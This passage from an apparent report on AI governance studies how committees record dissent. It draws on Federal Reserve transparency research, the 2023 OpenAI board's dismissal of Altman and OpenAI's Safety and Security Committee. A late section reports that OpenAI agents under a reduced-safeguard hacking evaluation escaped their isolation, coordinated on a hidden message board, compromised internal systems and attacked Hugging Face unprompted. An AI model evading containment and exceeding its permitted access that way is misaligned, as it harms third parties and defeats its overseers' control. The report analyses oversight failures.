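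The experiment is imperfect because the change affected every member at once, and other things changed too. In February 1994 the committee announced a rate decision immediately for the first time, according to the economics blog Money and Banking. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) note in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* that staff began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed short interruptions. The economy was also changing, which affected what members had to discuss.

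### Less disagreement aloud, but the same votes

Greenspan had warned Congress that the committee "could not function effectively" if members worried about their half-formed ideas becoming public. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether members became less willing to disagree with him. At each meeting Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded, and then the committee voted. Meade had read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and coded 1,205 responses according to whether the speaker accepted the proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate.

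After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with Greenspan aloud, even after accounting for economic conditions and inflation forecasts, but their votes did not change. They also became less likely to object in discussion and then vote for the proposal. Meade and Stasavage conclude that publication hindered free deliberation and may have let Greenspan's views dominate.

This would be a serious loss for a safety committee. A member who says "I'm not sure these tests were long enough" and then votes yes doesn't add a dissenting vote, but may persuade colleagues to ask for another week of testing. If the member keeps quiet, the vote is the same and nobody asks for more testing.

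The public could already see members' votes before 1993, so the lack of change in voting afterward does not prove that publishing votes is harmless. Members may have been withholding dissent at the vote all along. Meade found much more disagreement in the discussions than in the voting record.

### Better preparation and less debate

Hansen and colleagues studied the same change with software that sorts words into topics, such as inflation or trade. They also counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. They separated the two main parts of each meeting. Members prepare in advance for the discussion of the economy, while in the discussion of interest rates they react to the chair's proposal.

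In the rate discussion, the average member spoke about 30% more words after 1993 but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members gave longer speeches and engaged less with one another. But comparing averages cannot rule out other causes, such as changes in the economy.

Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability, so a published transcript can affect a newcomer's reputation more. If concern about reputation explains the change, newcomers should react more strongly. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all members equally, such as a recession. The table gives the estimated change for a member relative to a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the average before November 1993.

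| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | 48% more | 78% more |
| Statements made | No clear difference | 34% fewer |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | 52% fewer |
| Topics | Less like colleagues' topics | A narrower range |
| Estimated probability of not voicing dissent | Not measured | 3.5% higher |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more, which economists call a discipline effect. They also joined in less once the chair had made a proposal, which suggests conformity. The same comparison, run as if the change had happened in October 1990, showed no similar pattern, so the differences probably did not come from an earlier trend.

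The evidence on dissent is weaker than that on questions and statements. The 3.5% figure is an estimate based on the topics members discussed, and it lost statistical significance when the researchers used 70 topics instead of 40. Meade and Stasavage coded disagreement directly and also found no significant difference between newer and more experienced members, although the difference was in the same direction.

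Hansen and colleagues weighed the discipline effect against the conformity effect by measuring whether other members later took up the topics a member had raised. By this measure, newcomers gained influence, including over what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting. They conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong, and probably stronger, but they do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

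By this measure, a newcomer who sticks to the committee's usual topics may appear influential without having persuaded anyone. That cannot easily explain the whole result, because newcomers' remarks on the economy became less like their colleagues' and still gained influence within the same meeting. But members can influence which topics are discussed without being willing to oppose the chair, so a safety committee could have better-informed members and still have no one prepared to dissent.

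### Why experts hide disagreement

Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, offer a theory of why committee members who want to look competent present a united front. In the simplest version, which they set out in a 2005 draft, two experts must decide whether to go ahead with a project that is a bad idea unless conditions turn out to be favorable. A competent expert always judges the conditions correctly, while an incompetent one is right half the time. Neither expert knows whether they are competent.

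Two competent experts would always agree, so a disagreement shows that at least one of them is incompetent. Outsiders cannot tell which one, so both have a reason to hide the disagreement. A former vice chair of the Federal Reserve described the resulting policy: "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public."

The desire to look competent can also distort the decision. Suppose that half of all experts are competent and that the pair goes ahead only when both judge conditions to be good. Outsiders who see the project go ahead can infer that the two agreed and will put each expert's chance of being competent at 60%. If the project stops, the two may have disagreed, and outsiders will put the chance at about 45%. Experts who care enough about their reputations may therefore approve a project they should have rejected. If the project had looked like a good idea from the start,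 stopping it would have made them look more competent, so the theory does not imply that AI safety committees will always lean toward release.

Visser and Swank assume in their model that outsiders never learn how the project turned out. After an obvious disaster, a recorded dissent could make the dissenter look better than the other members. They acknowledge that some members want a reputation for independence, or need to show the group they represent that they voted as agreed. In a laboratory experiment, Renes and Visser (2018) found only limited evidence that people consciously form united fronts.

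A committee that must publish its discussions can also move its real debate into private conversations. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (2008) predicts that members will meet informally beforehand. Hansen and colleagues doubt that such meetings explain their results. Greenspan did visit governors individually before meetings, but the regional presidents worked in other cities, and the results became stronger when the researchers excluded the other governors. An AI company's safety committee would arrange private meetings much more easily, since its members may talk every day.

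### Dissenting votes in 2025 and 2026

A named vote with short reasons records only the position a member has chosen to defend, whereas a transcript also records every tentative question and mistake. The FOMC publishes both, but years apart. Its statement on the day of the decision names the dissenters and gives the interest rate each preferred. The minutes follow three weeks later and summarize the discussion without naming speakers. The transcript comes out at least five years after the meeting.

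FOMC members still dissent under these rules. In July 2025 two governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, voted for a rate cut when the majority held rates steady, and both published their reasons within days. That December three members opposed a quarter-point cut. Stephen Miran wanted a larger one, while Austan Goolsbee and Jeffrey Schmid wanted none. By July 2026 the new chair, Kevin Warsh, had faced the most dissents early in a chair's tenure since 1970, according to Reuters (Burns, 2026).

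In October 2026 the committee left rates unchanged, but Governor Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Reserve Bank, voted for a quarter-point increase (Central Banking, *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings*, 2026). President Trump was trying to fire Cook at the time, according to Irwin's *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* (2026).

These votes show that prompt publication does not stop determined members from dissenting, but they do not show how many others stayed silent. FOMC members also have unusual protection, since the chair cannot dismiss them and a governor's full term lasts 14 years. Some may gain from dissenting in public. Trump, who had appointed Waller, Bowman and Miran, was demanding lower rates in 2025, so their dissents were likely to please him.

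A record of votes also misses disagreements that never reach a vote. Warsh plans to hold some strategy meetings without a rate decision. Like Livingstone at Commonwealth Bank, a member who objects at one of these meetings will have no vote to cast.

### How soon to show a dissent, and to whom

The 1993 change affected how members spoke even though outsiders would not read the transcripts for five years, so a long delay does not guarantee candor. Such a delay also makes the record useless for stopping a decision, since an AI company may have replaced a model several times before outsiders read why a committee member opposed its release.

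When Hansen and colleagues wrote, members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee debated freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements of their positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank promised to publish transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues favor this arrangement because members can speak freely while they are making up their minds, and will prepare their reasons carefully when those reasons must be published.

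A safety committee could similarly discuss a model without a verbatim record, then have each member sign a vote and a short explanation. Any body that can stop the release, such as the full board, needs to see a dissent before the model is released. Publication can wait longer, especially for explanations that would help attackers.

Keeping a dissent from the public will not protect a member whose manager reads it and decides whether to reappoint them. The Federal Reserve studies suggest that members worry about whoever can affect their careers. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Reserve Bank, said that a young president with "a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more cautiously. Staff on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may have more reason to worry about their managers than about people reading a transcript five years later.

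## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

Unlike the staff on the Safety Advisory Group, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had power over the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. In November 2023, four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman, who also sat on the board. Within five days he was chief executive again, and three of those four directors were leaving the board.

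Much of what the public knows about these events comes from the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Former directors testified under oath, but they were recalling events from years earlier, and Musk's lawyers had an interest in testimony that made Altman look dishonest.

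### What directors said they were not told

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, joined the board in late 2021. ChatGPT launched a year later, and Toner testified that the directors learned of the launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She had said the same in a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) quoted: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."

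Toner claimed that nobody told the directors about the launch of ChatGPT. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That may explain why management did not think the launch needed the board's attention, but it does not contradict Toner's claim.

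Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who became a director in 2018, testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. She described lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Altman rejected this portrayal. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I believe so." Asked about business associates who had called him a liar, he said he had "heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

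### Microsoft's release in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review potentially risky models before release. Toner testified that its procedures became "less slapdash" over time, but she still worried about its "fragility" (Local News Matters, 2026).

Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified about the release, and counts it among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes the release as a test and reports that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board about it. Microsoft had skipped the review, so the directors' complaint against Altman was that he had kept the release from them.

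*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also reports that Toner later found the DSB had given only one approval, although the directors had understood there were more. If the DSB had sent its signed approvals straight to the directors, they would not have had to rely on Altman's word in either case.

### What Altman said about GPT-4 Turbo

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, concerns Altman's account of what the company's lawyers had said. McCauley testified that he had been dishonest about the launch by wrongly citing the legal department, according to a Business Insider article reposted by SarkariForms. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had incorrectly told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board.

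Witnesses seem to disagree about whether GPT-4 Turbo went through a DSB review. In Local News Matters' account of Toner's testimony, OpenAI released the model without a review after Altman told the directors that it did not need one. But AI Directory, a less established source, reports that Murati said she sent the model through the DSB anyway. Altman could have made that statement to the directors whether or not the review took place.

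OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, raised this point with Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Altman. She asked whether he knew if the model had gone through the DSB, and whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He did not know the answer to either question. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Eddy's questions suggest that OpenAI disputed the accusation, but they are not evidence that a review took place.

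A dated decision from the Deployment Safety Board would settle whether the model had been reviewed, and a written opinion from the legal department would settle what the lawyers had advised. Public accounts of the trial cite neither document. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts. On that assumption, he thought the board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

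### Sutskever's 52 pages

The most detailed known record of the directors' concerns is a 52-page document that Sutskever wrote in 2023. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He had already discussed Altman with the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and at least one of them, probably D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots.

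Sutskever sent the document only to those three directors, as a disappearing email. He worried about leaks and feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman, which also went to directors. The document on Altman survived and became an exhibit in the lawsuit, and Sutskever's lawyers kept a copy of the one on Brockman.

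Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She was also Sutskever's source for the claim that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, for similar behavior. Murati had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, whom Sutskever never asked. Sutskever also did not discuss GPT-4 Turbo with Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal view Altman had allegedly misreported. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the document, Sutskever replied that it "didn't occur" to him.

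Sutskever had suggested in the document that the directors talk to several employees. He did not know whether they had, and did not recall discussing it with the directors. He testified that secondhand knowledge can be useful but is "an invitation for further investigation". The document shows what the directors had read before they voted, but is much weaker evidence that each accusation was true.

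Murati had also set out her criticisms in a memo to Altman, according to a forum comment in *An OA update*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Murati, Toner and Sutskever had begun to document his conduct. All of this was private correspondence or personal notes, outside the board's official record.

### Whether any concern reached the minutes

The public record does not show that any director recorded a dissent, or a concern about Altman, in the board's formal minutes before November 2023. Such an entry may still exist, since OpenAI does not publish its minutes. The lawsuit was mainly about OpenAI's change from a charity to a business, so neither side had much reason to search the minutes for directors' objections. But the witnesses who described their distrust of Altman relied on memory, messages and Sutskever's document.

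The board did hold formal votes. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023 who has four children with Musk, voted for the 2023 contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Musk called that deal the moment when the other founders "stole the charity", and Eddy used Zilis's vote to undermine him. Zilis testified that a different proposal, to buy energy from the nuclear fusion company Helion, gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach. Altman and Brockman disclosed that they had a financial interest in Helion and did not vote. Local News Matters mentions no formal objection from Zilis.

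Toner made her best-known criticism in a paper she co-wrote in October 2023. It discussed criticism of OpenAI's safeguards and, as Sutskever recalled, praised its rival Anthropic. Altman told her the paper concerned him because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Sutskever and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and Sutskever supported the idea at least once. Independent directors in China who objected also risked their seats, though Toner's paper was a public criticism and not a vote.

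Altman was on the board and Brockman chaired it, so both would normally have seen draft minutes that recorded a director's concern about Altman. The independent directors could have met without them and kept separate minutes, as many boards do when they discuss a chief executive. Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until several departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. For most of that time, a recorded objection would have alerted Altman while the dissenters lacked the votes to remove him.

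### Five days in November

The directors told Altman of their decision by video call on Friday, November 17. OpenAI announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The table mainly follows the chronology in Fan and Nguyen, but uses Sutskever's testimony for the talks with Anthropic.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 17 | The board announced Altman's dismissal, made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned as president. |
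| November 18 | Investors and employees pressed for Altman's return. That weekend, directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. |
| November 19 | The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch. |
| November 20 | Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. |
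| November 21–22 | The directors agreed to bring Altman back under a new board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. |

Nobody could legally overrule the directors. The nonprofit had no stockholders who could vote them out, and Microsoft could not reverse their decision. But OpenAI needed its staff, and Microsoft had assured all of them jobs at its new subsidiary, which made their threat to resign credible. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a nonprofit with almost nobody to do its research.

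The board also gave employees little reason to stay. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives threatened at one meeting to quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. The employees wrote in their letter that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They objected to both the dismissal and the board's handling of it, and rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe.

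Executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled her answer as even blunter. A nonprofit meant to benefit humanity could in principle decide to close its business, but few employees were likely to support a board that seemed willing to do so without explaining why.

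Sutskever and Murati had both supplied evidence against Altman, but they then signed the letter for his return. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Toner complained that Murati had not wanted to tell her team about her part in the board's decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and did not realize that "she was the wind" (quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*).

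Campbell's testimony suggests that someone could sign the letter without trusting Altman. She worked on safety and later worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones, but at the time she understood that his return was the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart.

### The outside review

As part of the settlement, Taylor and Summers oversaw the law firm WilmerHale's investigation of the dismissal. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety. They also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman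 rejoined the board when OpenAI announced the results.

OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation. No full written report has become public, if one exists, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers assessed the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo or whether they found relevant minutes. The commenter in *An OA update* had heard that the investigators looked only at the firing and did not offer witnesses confidentiality, which could have discouraged employees from speaking frankly. Sutskever confirmed that the investigators interviewed him, but said he was too removed from the process to judge its integrity.

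The finding on product safety fits what Toner said soon after the dismissal. In an interview described by Fortune (2023), she said the reason was a lack of trust and not AI safety. But the two are hard to separate, because a board that cannot rely on the chief executive's account of safety reviews has a safety problem even if every model the company releases is harmless.

### The trial and its verdict

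Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business and award tens of billions of dollars. Musk's lawyers used the former directors' testimony to argue that Altman had escaped the nonprofit's control. But the legal claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the jury did not have to decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

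On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it, accepted it and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk had three years to bring a claim and sued in 2024. OpenAI argued that he could not recover for any harm before August 2021, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

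The jurors therefore never decided whether Altman had misled the directors. They also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, or on OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its employees, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

Musk would probably have lost his case even with better minutes about Altman's candor, because the time limit depended on when he could have sued, and dated documents on that question helped OpenAI. Records that Eddy showed to Zilis indicated that Musk had known about the for-profit subsidiary and had considered investing in it.

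### Whether a dated record would have kept Altman out

Suppose the minutes of a meeting before GPT-4 Turbo's release had stated: "Mr. Altman reported that the legal department considers a DSB review unnecessary. A director asked to see the advice in writing." Kwon could have confirmed or corrected this within a day. If Altman had misreported the advice, the directors would have had dated, witnessed proof that he had made a false statement about a safety matter. If he had reported it accurately, they would have dropped the accusation, which Sutskever instead accepted secondhand.

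With several entries like this, the directors could have shown the executives who demanded an explanation what Altman had told the board and what it later found, without exposing Murati as their source. Keeping minutes would also have forced the directors to raise their concerns with Altman before the vote, which would have addressed one of WilmerHale's criticisms. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and a board that had followed up each concern in writing would have been better prepared.

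But a better explanation probably would not have changed enough minds by Monday. Employees were worried about their jobs and the company's survival, Microsoft was offering to hire them, and investors had money at stake. These pressures would have existed whether or not Altman had been honest. Even Sutskever, who had written the evidence, signed the letter. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. The directors' biggest mistake may therefore have been misjudging how much support Altman had, which they would not have learned from minutes.

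A written record might have convinced Microsoft or a few senior executives to stay neutral, and Murati's support alone could have mattered a great deal. But the directors would have had to share the record with them before the announcement, and someone might then have warned Altman. Minutes kept in the board's files would not have helped that weekend, and neither did Sutskever's disappearing email.

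A record would have been more useful to the directors before the crisis. After learning of the release in India, they could have recorded a rule in the minutes that no model would be released until they had received the DSB's signed approval. Altman would then have had to comply or openly defy the board over a single release, and few employees would have threatened to resign over that dispute.

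## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024

Six months after Altman returned as chief executive, OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Its members can now halt a single release, a much smaller step than dismissing the chief executive. OpenAI has published little about how they use this power.

### From advisers to overseers

According to OpenAI's announcement in May 2024, six of the committee's nine members worked for the company: Altman, the chief scientist, and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. The other three were outside directors: Bret Taylor, who chaired the committee, Adam D'Angelo, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. OpenAI said Altman was still a member when Zico Kolter joined in August.

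In September 2024, Altman, Taylor and the staff members on the committee left it. Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, only D'Angelo had kept a board seat. Under the changes described in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee had already reviewed the evaluations of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The update mentions no vote on o1 and no individual member's opinion.

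The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's center for testing AI models, where he will take no part in OpenAI matters or in any model evaluations. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

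Christiano has publicly put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 15% over three years, and has written that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot verify how he votes on the committee unless OpenAI publishes his votes.

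An Inside Philanthropy profile also lists D'Angelo and Nakasone as members. If Seligman is still on the committee, it now has five members, and three can outvote the other two.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan for about a year, and they agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. Kolter said the commitments largely confirmed the committee's existing authority (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But OpenAI must now give California advance notice of any material change to that authority, whereas previously it could have made one without telling anyone.

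The table shows the main provisions on safety oversight in the memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025).

| Paragraph | What OpenAI agreed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This also covers decisions by the committee's members. | How anyone would show which interests they considered |
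| 9 | The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. | Which actions count |
| 10 | The chair does not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings, and receives the information its directors regularly get and anything else they get on safety. | Information that management gives to neither board |
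| 11 | The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release that OpenAI's risk thresholds would otherwise permit. | How many members must agree |
| 18 | Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee will be available to meet the attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. | Meetings with the safety committee |

Paragraph 8 is stricter than the law on public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance stockholders' interests against other interests. Suppose the committee votes three to two to clear a model, and the minutes record a dissenter's objection that the majority relied on the cost of launching after a competitor. At OpenAI, that objection would be evidence that the majority considered a factor the charter forbids them to consider, whereas in an ordinary public benefit corporation it would be a complaint about how directors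 balanced legitimate interests.

The memorandum does not require minutes, named votes or a record of dissent. It limits the reasons members may act on but does not require anyone to record those reasons. OpenAI probably keeps minutes anyway, as most boards do, but minutes with only one line per release would not breach the memorandum.

The nonprofit's board set out the committee's detailed powers in a unanimous written consent adopted on September 15, 2024, but the full text is not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to release the text and the relevant parts of the contract, since outsiders cannot otherwise tell what "safety and security" covers.

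Delaware obtained matching commitments on the committee's powers and chair, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes. Both states would therefore learn in advance of a plan to weaken the committee, but neither agreement requires OpenAI to tell them if committee members were divided over a release.

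When OpenAI restructured, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The other three committee members therefore had duties to a business that earns money from releases. Delaware required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano fits that description, because he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

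### What an attorney general can demand

California's attorney general also has powers that do not depend on the memorandum. State law gives the office primary responsibility for supervising charities, including those from other states that do business or hold assets in California. Section 12588 of the state's Government Code lets the attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes, and order people to give information under oath and to produce books and papers.

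The attorney general could therefore demand the committee's minutes and question its members, much as a bank examiner could. If the minutes left out a dissent, the dissenting member could still describe it under oath. OpenAI might claim privilege over legal advice, but a vote or safety objection does not become legal advice merely because a lawyer wrote it down.

Bank examiners routinely read minutes, whereas an attorney general would need a reason to ask for them. A member who lost a vote could provide that reason, but the memorandum doesn't provide for meetings between the attorney general and the safety committee. Under the memorandum, the attorney general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense only to review certain major changes, such as a change of control. The office would have to find and pay its own experts to judge whether a dissenter was right that a model needed more testing.

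Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". This partly makes up for the law on public benefit corporations, which lets only stockholders sue. A record showing that the committee had ignored its mission could matter to the attorney general.

### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

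Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* the following spring that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said its questions or requests for more data before a final review had also caused delays on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain, he said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

This testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases. It was given under oath, and the coalition that reported it is generally critical of OpenAI. But Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission, so testimony that a nonprofit committee was delaying the company's products also helped OpenAI's defense.

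Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee has asked only for delays that management was willing to accept. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know which models the committee delayed, for how long and why, and whether its members were unanimous or narrowly divided. Kolter's published remarks cover none of this.

His two answers do not necessarily conflict. The requests may have come after the interview, and a witness cannot refuse to answer as easily as an interviewee. The testimony suggests that OpenAI could publish an annual count of delays without revealing weaknesses in its models.

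A record of only dissenting votes would miss the informal delays. A member who delays a release for a week by asking for more data has constrained management more than one who votes no and loses. But the Federal Reserve studies suggest that a more detailed record could discourage the questions that seem to have caused most of the committee's delays.

### What OpenAI's frameworks require in writing

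Most safety decisions go through the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) before any director sees them, and management can override the SAG's advice. The table combines the records that OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026).

| Stage | What OpenAI undertakes to write down | Rule on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| SAG's advice | The reports it received, its decision and its reasoning | None on members who disagree |
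| Management's decision | A justification for accepting the model's risks, and public reasons for major releases | None requiring a reply to advice that management rejects |
| SSC's review | Nothing specified | None |
| Material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* | A published list of changes, with reasons, within 30 days | None on publishing the SSC's view |

If the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends two more weeks of testing and the chief executive releases the model immediately, OpenAI's files should contain the SAG's reasoning and a justification for the release. The justification should take the SAG's recommendations into account, but it need not explain why management rejected them. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could compare the two documents if it asked for them. Neither framework requires management to tell the committee each time it overrides the SAG.

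Employees may be the first to notice an override of the SAG. They can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, unless the material is highly sensitive. They can also report suspected violations of the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI promises to investigate. But the framework allows overrides, so an employee who objected only to the override might have no violation to report.

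The *Preparedness Framework* also predates the restructuring and does not mention the committee's own power to halt a release. OpenAI could correct this by updating the framework, but *Not For Private Gain* notes that the company had left it unchanged for 17 months despite promising to review it at least once a year.

The coalition calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one, partly because OpenAI only "may" seek outside experts' views under it. When announcing the newer framework, by contrast, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The difference hardly matters for the treatment of disagreement, because the newer framework refers readers back to the older one for decisions about releases.

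### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

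Not For Private Gain compiled the following chronology from what OpenAI and its staff disclosed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began communicating on an improvised message board. A team noticed that month but did not understand its significance. |
| June 27 | Responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". |
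| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then patched. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. |

About 700 agents carried out more than 17,000 actions in the attack over a weekend, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

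OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing its investigation. The committee's role before the attack is unknown, including whether anyone told it about the earlier failures to contain the agents. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by September 11, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

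The coalition argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack. The June 27 advice supports this, because responders had connected the activity to a particular test and considered stopping it. But hindsight makes scattered signs look clearer than they were, and the team that saw the message board in May did not know about the July server crash.

The responders gave their advice without a board vote. If one of them had wanted to stop the evaluation, the committee's minutes would not mention it unless someone had reported the disagreement to the committee. Paragraph 10 of the memorandum would not have guaranteed such a report, because it gives the chair whatever safety information the company's board receives, and staff may have told neither body. No public evidence shows whether the warnings got no further than management, as apparently happened with the bad test results at Blue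 Bell.

It is also unclear whether the committee could have ordered the evaluation to stop. The memorandum expressly mentions halting a release, but these models were still in testing. However, the committee also oversees safety practices during development, and its approval right covers the company's safety and security actions, so it would have had a good argument that it could stop the evaluation.

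Committee members serve part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. In 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told the Associated Press that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Five part-time directors cannot follow thousands of agents, so they depend on employees to decide which problems need the directors' attention.

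### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

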